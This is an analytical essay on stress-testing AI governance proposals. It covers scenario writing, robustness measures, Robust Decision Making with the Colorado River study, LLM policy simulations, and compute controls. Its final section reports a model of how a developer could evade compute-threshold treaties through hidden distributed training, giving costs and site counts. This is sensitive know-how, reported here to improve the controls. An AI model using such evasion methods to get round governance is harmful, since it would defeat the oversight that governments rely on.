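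The group found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI that could program better than any human. While writing the story, it noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check that both sides were complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. It added a crash programme for developing the technology to an earlier part of the story, and changed what it recommends that governments do now. In Dewar's terms, the group had found an unstated load-bearing assumption and added a shaping action.

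Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology is one to two years from ready. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (Friedman, 2026) reports that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist and core work has not started or is not on track. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

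A story can expose weaknesses besides inconsistency. Some proposals have almost no content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of human-level AI may find they can't say who would do what. Others rest on a bad analogy. Governments have often retrained workers whose jobs were automated, but if AI can do any job, it can also do the ones people retrain for. A goal may also lack a next step. Many people want the United States to beat China to human-level AI, but far fewer have said what it should do with a one-year lead. Finally, a policy may have no effect on the main danger in the story. The AI Futures Project makes this criticism of liability in a race between companies.

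This last test is unfair to modest proposals, and the group accepts that a policy can be worthwhile without solving the whole problem. It suggests that anyone making a modest proposal write a story in which the policy does matter, then consider how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to write it. Even an ambitious proposal needs a good story, but the story alone is not enough to justify adopting it.

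The method has drawbacks, most of which the group admits. Uncertainty is hard to express in a story, where it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises a company "with 38% probability". Readers can't tell which details matter, so they may argue about trivial ones. The more serious risk is that writers become attached to their scenario, since people tend to overrate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine. Writers may also grow more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. The group's answer is to use outside reviewers and write many scenarios with different starting conditions. That would help, but stories as long as *AI 2040* take a small team about a year, so most authors will have to settle for a page or two for each future.

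Incentives are another problem, so the group advises writers to check whether everyone in the story is already doing what best serves their interests. A government that signs an agreement, for example, will probably look for ways out of it. A reader objected that this check fails with leaders like President Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim more than any national interest. The group had partly anticipated this in a footnote, which allows for leaders who act against their interests as long as the writer explains why. But it is still hard to write a whim into a story without seeming to cheat, so stories will tend to include too few.

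*AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026, has the opposite problem. As Astral Codex Ten explains, it assumes that America acts wisely but has America's rivals behave realistically. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't stipulate the political change the policy depends on. The objection is right about what the story can test. Readers can learn how China might respond to a sensible American offer, but not whether Washington would make the offer or keep its word. The group presents the plan only as a recommendation, and Friedman reports that the authors individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. A commenter on the announcement asked the group at least to list the political assumptions, which is the first step of Assumption-Based Planning. In a later post, the group invites others to write versions with different assumptions. A version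 with an ordinary American president would be especially useful.

### Why one broken link is enough

With either method, an analyst still has to judge whether a proposal has passed. In the stress test of Western Australian universities, Poudyal froze the scenarios, the scoring rules and the universities' documents on 20 July 2026, before assessing any cases.

The 15 scenarios cover five kinds of activity, each at three levels of AI independence. In one series, an AI first helps a student privately during a lecture, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal. Testing each scenario at five universities gave 75 cases.

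For each case, Poudyal scored six links in the university's response from 0 to 3:

- whether the documents recognise the situation
- whether someone has the authority and criteria to decide
- whether the rules are compatible
- whether an affected person can follow a procedure
- whether safeguards cover the main risks
- whether the university can detect change and revise its rules

A case counted as resolved if the rules themselves settled it. It counted as resolved through structured discretion if a named person could decide it using stated criteria and a set procedure, and there was a way to have the decision reviewed. Nearly all the other cases were indeterminate. No university had rules that directly contradicted each other.

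| Role of the AI | Resolved | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts largely on its own | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 55 |

Poudyal doesn't average the six scores because a strong link can't make up for a broken one. A case that scored 3 on everything except authority, where it scored 1, would average 2.7 out of 3. That looks excellent, but nobody would have a proper basis for making the decision. A case that scored 2 on everything would have a lower average but might still be workable, if somebody could decide and somebody else could review the decision.

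The universities did best where AI resembled something they already regulated. All four resolved cases of delegation concerned assessed work, where the universities had long-standing rules about cheating and authorship. All 15 cases about identity and representation were indeterminate, even the one in which an AI only helped privately in a lecture. Every university could handle an AI that remembered a student's work within one course, but none could handle one that built a profile across several courses, because no one was clearly responsible for dealing with it.

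Authority was the most common weak point. Five of the 55 indeterminate cases were near misses, and the other 50 all had a gap in authority. In 30 of those, it was the only outright failure. These 30 results depend on the decision to score a merely generic role as a failure. A more lenient scorer might have called many of them incomplete but workable. Poudyal acknowledges that the cut-offs need outside validation.

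Poudyal worked alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would reach the same scores. The scenarios with independent AI are deliberately severe and do not predict what universities will face. The figures are weak evidence about universities outside Western Australia. Refusing to average is more widely useful than the percentages because it depends on how decisions work, not on this sample.

The same reasoning applies to national policy. For the reporting duty to prevent harm, a company has to file, an official has to read the report and recognise the danger, and someone needs the legal power to intervene. Then the company has to comply, or a court has to force it to. If there were six such steps and each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole response would work only 53 per cent of the time. In a depression the steps would not be independent, since one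 round of budget cuts could remove both the official who reads the report and the lawyer who would go to court.

Governments can address this by providing more than one way to reach a decision, which Poudyal's scoring does not directly measure. A law might let state attorneys general ask a court to halt a dangerous training run when the federal agency fails to act. That would help if the agency had lost its staff, but not if the government had stopped obeying the courts.

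## How robustness is defined and measured

One proposal may do well in three futures and terribly in a fourth, while another is mediocre in all four. Comparing them requires a rule for combining the results, and the common rules often disagree. i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) defines a robust plan in two ways, as one whose expected performance depends only weakly on the uncertainties and as one that leaves little cause for regret however the future turns out. These definitions can favour different plans.

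### Three options and four futures

Suppose a legislature is choosing between three AI policies, X, Y and Z. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how well each would work in four background futures.

| Option | Continuity | Economic collapse | Authoritarian consolidation | Rapid transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Y | 65 | 60 | 25 | 45 |
| Z | 60 | 50 | 35 | 40 |

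In the formulas below, u(f) is an option's score in future f, p(f) is the probability of that future, and b(f) is the best score any option gets in f. The expected values use a probability of 70 per cent for continuity and 10 per cent for each of the other futures.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Sum of p(f) × u(f) | Average score, weighted by probability | 66 | 58.5 | 54.5 |
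| Maximin | Minimum of u(f) | Worst score; the highest wins | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Minimax regret | Maximum of b(f) − u(f) | Largest shortfall from the best option; the lowest wins | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Satisficing | Number of futures with u(f) ≥ m, divided by the number of futures | Share of futures in which the option reaches a minimum m, here 30 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

X has the highest expected value, at 0.7 × 80 + 0.1 × (40 + 10 + 50) = 66. Its very poor score under authoritarian consolidation barely affects this total, since raising it from 10 to 35 would add only 2.5 points.

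Maximin needs no probabilities. It ranks options by their worst score, which puts Z first. All three options do worst under consolidation, so only their scores in that future affect the ranking. X could score 100 in the other three futures and still rank below Z.

To find the minimax regret, an analyst compares each score with the best one in the same column. X has no regret under continuity or transformation, but falls 20 points short of Y under collapse and 25 short of Z under consolidation. Y is never more than 15 points short of the best option, so it ranks first. This measure doesn't penalize an option for scoring low in a future where every option scores low. Y scores only 25 under consolidation, but no option scores more than 35 there.

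Satisficing results depend heavily on the minimum chosen. If the minimum is 30, only Z reaches it in every future. If it is 45, Y does best, reaching it in three futures while X and Z reach it in two each. If it is 70, only X reaches it in any future. The minimum therefore needs its own justification, such as the smallest share of dangerous models that an agency must catch. A proposal that succeeds in three-quarters of the listed futures does not necessarily have a 75 per cent chance of success, though the result is easy to misread that way.

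The two definitions from i2Insights give different results here as well. Z's scores depend least on which future occurs, varying by 25 points compared with 40 for Y and 70 for X, but Y leaves the least cause for regret.

Regret also depends on which options are compared. Nobody would choose a fourth option that scored 60 under consolidation and 10 everywhere else, since its regret under continuity would be 70. But adding it would raise the best score under consolidation to 60, which would increase Y's largest regret to 35 and Z's only to 25, so Z would now win. A lobbyist who wanted Z could therefore make it win by adding a proposal that nobody would choose. It is safer to include only options that somebody would seriously adopt.

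The right measure depends on what is at stake. Maximin makes sense if the worst result would be permanent, as with a dictatorship that AI made impossible to remove. It makes less sense if no policy could prevent failure in the worst future, because small differences between the policies' results there would then determine which one is chosen. Regret suits that case better. Satisficing fits when a law or treaty already sets a minimum.

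### How likely would continuity have to be?

X won on expected value only because continuity had a probability of 70 per cent. A real analyst would struggle to defend any such figure, because expert estimates about AI are unstable. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, surveyed experts' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023. Wording the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

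The analyst can instead ask how likely continuity would have to be for X to be the best choice. If its probability is p and the other futures share the rest equally, the expected values are:

- X: 80p + 100(1 − p)/3
- Y: 65p + 130(1 − p)/3
- Z: 60p + 125(1 − p)/3

X beats Y when 15p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is greater than 0.4. Y always beats Z, so X is the best option if continuity is more than 40 per cent likely, and Y is the best if it is less likely.

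This threshold helps people who disagree about probabilities. A legislator who thinks continuity is 90 per cent likely and one who thinks it is 50 per cent likely should both vote for X, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. If the second legislator's figure were 20 per cent, the disagreement would matter, but they would only have to discuss whether continuity is more or less than 40 per cent likely, which is much easier to discuss than an exact probability. The threshold also stays the same when a new survey changes everyone's forecasts.

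The threshold depends on how the analyst divides the remaining probability among the other futures. If all of it goes to authoritarian consolidation, X is the best option only when continuity is more than about 56 per cent likely, and below that Z is best. If all of it goes to rapid transformation, X is always best. The analyst should therefore report the threshold for several divisions.

### Robust Decision Making

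Robust Decision Making applies the same reasoning to hundreds or thousands of futures. It starts with framing, in which the people involved in a decision list the uncertainties outside their control, the policies they could adopt, the results they care about, and the relationships among them. For a duty to report large training runs, the uncertainties might include the agency's budget and the cost of training a dangerous model. The policies might be different compute thresholds, and the result might be the share of dangerous runs that the agency stops. The relationships are the hardest to specify, because somebody has to say, for example, how many fewer reports the agency would read if it lost a fifth of its staff.

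Analysts set a range for each uncertainty and sample combinations of values, with each combination representing one future. A common technique, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each range into equal intervals and draws one value from each interval, so a few hundred futures cover every range evenly. A computer simulation calculates how each policy performs in each future.

This produces far too many results for anyone to read, so the next step, scenario discovery, searches them for simple conditions under which a policy usually fails. One widely used algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every future and trims a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of failures in the box. It does this again and again. The analyst then picks one of the resulting boxes, using two measures:

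- Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- Density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

In an invented example, a licensing law fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. One box contains the 150 futures in which the agency's budget has fallen by more than 40 per cent and companies submit more than 30 models a year. The law fails in 120 of them. The box's coverage is 60 per cent, because it contains 120 of the 200 failures. Its density is 80 per cent, so one in five of its futures is a false alarm. A smaller box might have fewer false alarms but would usually miss more of the failures. Analysts also want a box defined by only a few conditions, because people have to remember it and argue about it.

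In practice, boxes can fit the failures fairly loosely. The philosopher Casey Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) describes a study that compared 24 strategies for water planning on California's south coast. The analysts ran their model for 500 combinations of its 16 uncertain inputs. They counted the leading strategy as failing in any future where its cost exceeded another strategy's by more than a set amount. Using scenario discovery, they found two boxes, defined by only three of the inputs. The strategy supplied too little water in the "Rapid Growth" box and too much in the "Soft Landing" box. Together the boxes covered 75 per cent of the failures. Their densities were 61 and 63 per cent, so the strategy did not fail in nearly two in five of the futures inside them.

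The analysts next compare the trade-offs between policies, for instance by calculating how likely a box would have to be for a different policy to be the better choice. They then redesign the policies to cope with the conditions they have found, and test the new versions. Redesigning a policy changes the boxes, because each box describes the conditions in which one policy fails and may reveal little about other policies. Some studies also use a computer to search for further futures that would overturn the conclusion.

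### The Colorado River Basin Study

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010, the federal Bureau of Reclamation and the seven US states that share the river began studying whether it could keep meeting demand until 2060. Their 2012 study is one of the largest uses of Robust Decision Making in official planning.

The bureau's existing river simulation calculates month by month how water moves through 12 reservoirs, each with its own operating rules. Analysts took possible river flows from historical records, climate models and evidence of ancient climates. They combined these with six projections of demand and two sets of assumptions about operations to produce 23,508 futures.

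A future counted as a failure for the lower states if the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet. Under the existing management, this tended to happen when the long-term average flow was less than 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot) and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. The historical record already included conditions like these, so even someone who distrusted climate models had reason to prepare for them.

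The study then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, desalination and wastewater reuse, which the simulation introduced gradually as conditions worsened. In futures where the river's flow declined, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more emphasis on the environment protected the lake less well but cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion. A fourth package, containing only the measures common to the reliability and environmental packages, limited costs but could do less about shortages. The study left the choice between cost and reliability to the states, which went ahead with the measures that carried the least regret.

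A follow-up study in 2015 measured regret as the extra water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Keeping the existing management did badly in dry futures, while adopting every measure immediately did badly in wet ones. The study also estimated how likely a severe decline in the river would have to be to change the decision. If the probability were about 30 per cent, all the measures in the original study would probably be insufficient, and the region would need something more radical, such as water markets or new technology. The states could use that figure without agreeing on how fast the climate would change.

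### Working without a trusted model

AI governance has no equivalent of the bureau's river model. Engineers know how much water a dam releases under a given rule, but nobody knows how much a budget cut would reduce a regulator's chances of spotting a dangerous AI model, or how many companies would move model training abroad to avoid a licence.

*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) argues that predictive models fail when people need them most, because there are many options, the system is complex and nobody can assign good probabilities. Modellers often respond by adding detail. A model of Ukraine's harvest, for example, might separate wheat from rye and buckwheat, but this may not make the forecast more reliable. The extra detail also means that fewer people can understand the model or criticise its assumptions.

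Robust Decision Making came partly out of a dispute about whether models are useful if they cannot predict. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the combat modellers there to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics reasonably wondered what use that insight was. The later answer was that a model can help people compare decisions even if it cannot forecast the outcome. A combat model could have helped the British decide which ships to send by showing which mix of forces did acceptably under many assumptions about Argentine missiles.

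For example, an early climate study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. Projected emissions differed by up to a factor of ten across the 1,611 futures it examined, which made the model useless as a forecast. Even so, taxes alone and taxes combined with subsidies consistently did better than subsidies alone or no action. The combination was best unless climate damage was small or new technologies spread easily without help.

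But in that study, analysts could discard any future that did not reproduce the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years. AI governance has no comparable record. A model of chip supply could be checked against past sales, but no one has decades of data on frontier licensing, let alone on licensing under a government that ignores its courts. The relationships in a licensing model would mostly be guesses. Running it 20,000 times would only explore the consequences of those guesses, so a coverage of 75 per cent would look much more scientific than it was.

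Parts of the method still transfer. People can agree on a measure of success before comparing proposals, look for the conditions under which each proposal fails, and work out how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice. Small models can also help with narrow questions. If an agency can review 20 models a year and companies submit 30, the backlog grows by 10 a year, and anyone can check how a budget cut would affect it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) emphasises using several models together with public deliberation. For AI, companies might comply whenever compliance is cheap in one model and evade the rules whenever evasion is cheap in another. A policy that did well in both models would be more convincing than one that did well in only one.

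### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed Robust Decision Making study of an AI governance proposal. Mengesha recommends the method for AI companies' safety policies but does not run it. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) says people currently design AI governance frameworks without systematically simulating how companies and others would adapt to them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in the field and says its value lies in revealing unintended consequences, not in prediction.

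Two posts on online forums for people interested in AI safety explain how such a study might work. One proposes an agent-based model, a simulation in which governments, companies and members of the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. An algorithm would search for combinations of policies that performed well, and analysts would test these in tens of thousands of futures. The post sketches two such models, one for fairness and one for existential risk, but builds neither. The other post, from 2026, suggests an open-source model for think tanks to adapt, or a consultancy to adapt it for them. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and thought many think tanks might lack the capacity to take part. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues find in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that practical use of these methods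 remains limited in other fields too, partly because the resources are scattered.

Mengesha's own proposal could supply some of the missing evidence. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans saying what they would do in each. Modellers could use the filings to estimate how companies would react to a crisis. Companies might promise more than they intended to deliver, so Mengesha suggests bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

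Expert scoring is the cheapest substitute for a simulation. Experts fill in a table like the one for X, Y and Z, preferably alone at first, and then discuss the scores they disagree on most. Small disagreements can change the result. If Y scored 30 under consolidation instead of 25, it would meet the minimum of 30 in every future, as Z does. Analysts should therefore publish the range of scores as well as the averages.

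In a tabletop exercise, people play the officials or companies who have to respond to an imagined crisis. RAND has run a series of these exercises called "Day After Artificial General Intelligence". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) reports on one set. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on another, and proposes that the US government develop better biological surveillance, monitoring of proliferation and counterintelligence, with playbooks for using them. Exercises can bring out reactions that a modeller would not have thought of. But each exercise explores only a few paths through one crisis, and different players might choose differently, so it cannot show how often a policy would fail.

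Language models can examine far more combinations of policies than human players can. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used one to evaluate policies against political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism caused by AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested the measures, and the 31 against political manipulation can be combined in more than 2 billion ways. For each combination it tried, the system rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, then rated how severe and widespread the harm still was. A search algorithm kept the better combinations, mixed them and tested the new ones. The total score also included the public's preferences and the costs, which the four researchers estimated themselves.

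The best package depended heavily on how these three components were weighted. With equal weights, it usually contained one or two measures. When only the reduction in harm counted, it contained 11 on average. When the researchers ignored cost, the best package in two-thirds of the runs included at least one measure that they considered legally or technically unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. As with X, Y and Z, someone had to define success before the computer could identify the best package.

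The language model's ratings matched people's average ratings fairly well, with correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for how many people the harm affected. But this only shows that the model could imitate readers' judgments of how harmful a story seems. Barnett and colleagues stress that they measured perceived harm, not actual harm, and they call the work a proof of concept. They also did not vary the background future. Their stories take place in the United States about five years ahead, and the method does not test how the best package would perform if the economy collapsed or the government stopped obeying the courts. An analyst could write stories set in those futures and run the same search for $60 to $180 a run, but would still be measuring whether the policy sounded effective.

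Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared language models' predictions with what happened, which few researchers do. In a review they cite, 15 of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people judged the results only by whether they seemed plausible. In one test, models predicted whether each of 99 bills had passed. Given only a bill's text, a model scored 0.80, where 1 is perfect. A crude rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one scored 0.86. Information about earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89.

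Le and colleagues also asked models which groups a policy would help or harm. Having a separate simulated agent speak for each group gave worse predictions than asking one model about all the groups at once. In another experiment, an agent adopted a proposed action 5.8 per cent of the time by default and 35.5 per cent of the time after a partner argued for it. But listing the action as an option was enough alone to raise the figure to 40.5 per cent. If an analyst asks a simulated AI company how it would respond to a licensing law and lists "move abroad" among the choices, the company may choose it mainly because it was listed.

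The main models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Testing current models on past bills is difficult, though, because they may have learned the outcomes in training. Even perfect predictions of past legislation would mostly show that a simulator works when the future resembles the past, which is the case where a simulator is least needed for stress-testing.

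### Where did the probabilities go?

Many statisticians and philosophers object to measuring robustness without probabilities. On the Bayesian view, a rational person expresses uncertainty as probabilities, updates them as evidence arrives, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Someone who refuses to state probabilities still has to choose, and the choice will imply some. Those probabilities are then hidden in the selection of futures and the measure of success.

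The invented scores show what Bayesians mean. Z scores 10 points more than Y under authoritarian consolidation and at least 5 points less in every other future. It can therefore have the highest expected value only if consolidation is at least half as likely as the other three futures combined, a probability of at least one in three. A legislator who chooses Z because of maximin may not believe that a dictatorship is that likely, but is acting as if it were. Or the legislator cares more about avoiding very bad results than the scores reflect, in which case the scores need to change.

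The list of futures also implies probabilities. If all four futures count equally, Y has the highest average, but if the analyst lists consolidation three times, Z does. Such duplicates don't affect maximin or minimax regret, but adding a single extreme future can change their results.

Even when analysts simulate thousands of futures, their choices shape the results. If they sample changes to an agency's budget evenly between an 80 per cent cut and a 20 per cent rise, cuts will be four times as common as rises in the simulated futures. Helgeson notes that experts usually set these ranges, and that a wider range makes a factor more likely to appear in the scenarios the analysis identifies. Starting from one leading policy also shapes the results, because the scenarios then describe the factors that matter for that policy.

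A reader commenting on the forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* objected that the choice of scenarios was arbitrary. The author agreed that this was a fair point but replied that there are methods for selecting scenarios and that the approach still seemed better than the usual one. This is a weak defence on its own, since a Bayesian can also use careful methods to choose probabilities.

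Robust Decision Making introduces probabilities late in the analysis, once it is clear which ones matter. In Helgeson's account, experts need to assess only the few broad scenarios that affect the decision. For example, they might estimate the chance that an agency will lose more than 40 per cent of its budget without forecasting the whole economy. Analysts can also redraw the scenarios around each rival policy in turn, so that no single policy shapes the whole comparison.

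The reply is even stronger when a group has to decide. One person can always assign probabilities, but a legislature's hundreds of members will assign different ones, and the average may be one that no member believes. A threshold lets each member apply their own probabilities. Someone who thinks continuity is 55 per cent likely can compare that with the 40 per cent threshold and choose X by ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

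The objection does defeat the claim that a policy "succeeds in 80 per cent of futures" when analysts don't say how they chose the futures and what they counted as success. It is also a good reason to use evidence about probabilities where it exists. About one in eight countries with Freedom House's top rating lost it over twenty years. That rate is only a rough guide to the risk of authoritarian consolidation, but it is well below the one-in-three chance needed to justify Z. A supporter of Z would have to argue that AI has made the danger much greater, that the country is unusually vulnerable, or that the worst outcome is even worse than its score suggests.

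## Compute controls

Governments can count and restrict AI chips more easily than data or ideas, because the chips are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

### How the controls work

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has applied them to the most powerful AI chips bound for China and some other countries. The controls also cover the machines that make the chips. A Chinese company could get round them by renting chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. According to BIS (2026), a new rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),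 a seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly the performance of 760 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of compute.

Laws set compute thresholds in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 does so above 10²⁶. The usual estimate for a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters passes the Californian threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

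Chip tracking starts with a registry that records who owns each chip, from the factory to the scrapyard. A government can also check where a chip is by having a trusted server send it a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

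On-chip mechanisms would build the rules into the hardware. A chip might count its operations and stop at a limit, or it might need a new digital licence at intervals and slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed without one. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that governments could already use export controls, inspections and cloud companies' billing records. Location checks and registries need some more engineering. On-chip metering and off-switches still need research. Ansari expects that research to take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, and the new chips to take about four more years to become widespread.

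These controls share four assumptions: that dangerous models need a lot of compute, that large clusters of chips are visible, that few companies can supply the chips, and that the government in charge is trustworthy.

### Thresholds and cheaper training

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations because that is what it takes today to train a model with some dangerous ability. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same ability takes less compute every year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it will be 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ operations after t years. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of r from 3 to 60.

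The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take to perform the three-year amount.

| Yearly fall | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 18 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | About 6 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | About 20 hours |

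The 60-fold row is probably unrealistic, since it assumes the highest estimate holds for three years in a row. But even 10-fold progress would bring the ability within reach of a university department, and the law would not apply to it.

How much this matters depends on the danger. If the danger is a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold will miss later models that have that ability. The threshold will work much better if the danger is one company or country getting far ahead of the others, because the leaders will probably still be using the most compute.

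A fixed threshold also catches more harmless models as time passes. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a rate that multiplies it by 64 in three years. Ordinary commercial models would then exceed the old limit, and the regulator would have to read reports about all of them. Some researchers have already recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. Legislators could therefore face a strong case for raising a threshold while the compute needed to train dangerous abilities is falling.

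Developers can also add ability after training through inference scaling, in which a model reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. This uses compute each time the model runs. None of the EU, US and UK threshold regimes examined in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) counts that compute. Ansari gives the hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train directly but only 10²⁴ if the model uses extra compute when it runs. The developer pays for that extra compute with every use, so the method suits someone who needs a few very good answers better than someone with millions of customers.

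Distillation is another way to get around a compute threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its output to train a smaller "student" that stays under the limit. Requiring developers to report training runs would still cover the teacher, while a rule limited to models on the market would cover neither model.

A government might try to slow the erosion by limiting the compute available for research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated how much compute the published experiments had used, then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. Either a cap of eight H100s or one equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of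 them. By the same reasoning, export controls probably do little to slow algorithmic research in China, which already has enough chips for most such experiments.

The study may underestimate the effect of compute caps because it leaves out failed experiments, which may have used a lot of compute, and innovations that companies kept secret. It may also overestimate the effect because it assumes that researchers under a cap would have run the same experiments, when they would surely have economised. Caps might work better in future, because the amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, a cap of around 1,000 H100s could block about half of new innovations in 2028. In a rapid transformation, caps could become less effective if AI systems became good at finding improvements that need few experiments.

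### Hiding a training run

A frontier data centre is hard to hide because it can use more electricity than 80,000 homes, satellites can photograph it, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. But a developer could split the work among many small sites. Rahman (2026) modelled the cost of this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Rahman and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development, so neither has an obvious motive to exaggerate the weaknesses of compute controls.

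In Rahman's model, a wealthy developer tries to evade a proposed treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer splits training across sites that each stay just below the registration threshold. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the connections inside a data centre. Each site trains its own copy of the AI model for a number of steps, then sends a compressed record of the changes, and the sites average their results.

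The copies diverge between exchanges, and compression loses a little information. Rahman therefore multiplies the raw compute by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. Each site also has limited memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal, and Rahman applies a second factor for the resulting loss of quality. The table gives the cheapest way to reach each threshold within about two years. The last column shows how much compute an ordinary data centre would need to train an equally good model.

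| Threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (proposed treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ (SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A threshold of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ is therefore cheap to evade. The result for 10²⁶ is less alarming than it looks, because a developer who secretly spent $3.8 billion would get a model that an ordinary data centre could train with about a fifth of the compute. Nobody has tried a run on this scale, and the largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Rahman took the main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and accepts that they become very uncertain above 10²⁶.

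The two-year limit assumes that a treaty has already slowed AI progress. A long training run makes sense only if technology changes slowly, since otherwise a rival can start later with better methods and finish first. Rahman calculates that at current rates of progress, no training run should last more than about four and a half months. Rahman argues that evasion would still be feasible in six months, but would require roughly four times the hardware, costing about $15 billion for a 10²⁶ training run. A rapid transformation would therefore make slow, hidden training less attractive, but it would also reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model.

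Slower internet connections would hinder evasion. At 10 megabits per second, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But the average American home already has a much faster connection, and no government is likely to slow everyone down. Rahman prefers registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, which makes them very useful for hidden training. Counting memory would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP by about half.

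Rahman also recommends paying whistleblowers, because a developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain them. This would work well against a private company in a country with a free press. It would do little against a government's own secret project, and people would be reluctant to report anything to a government that punished its critics.

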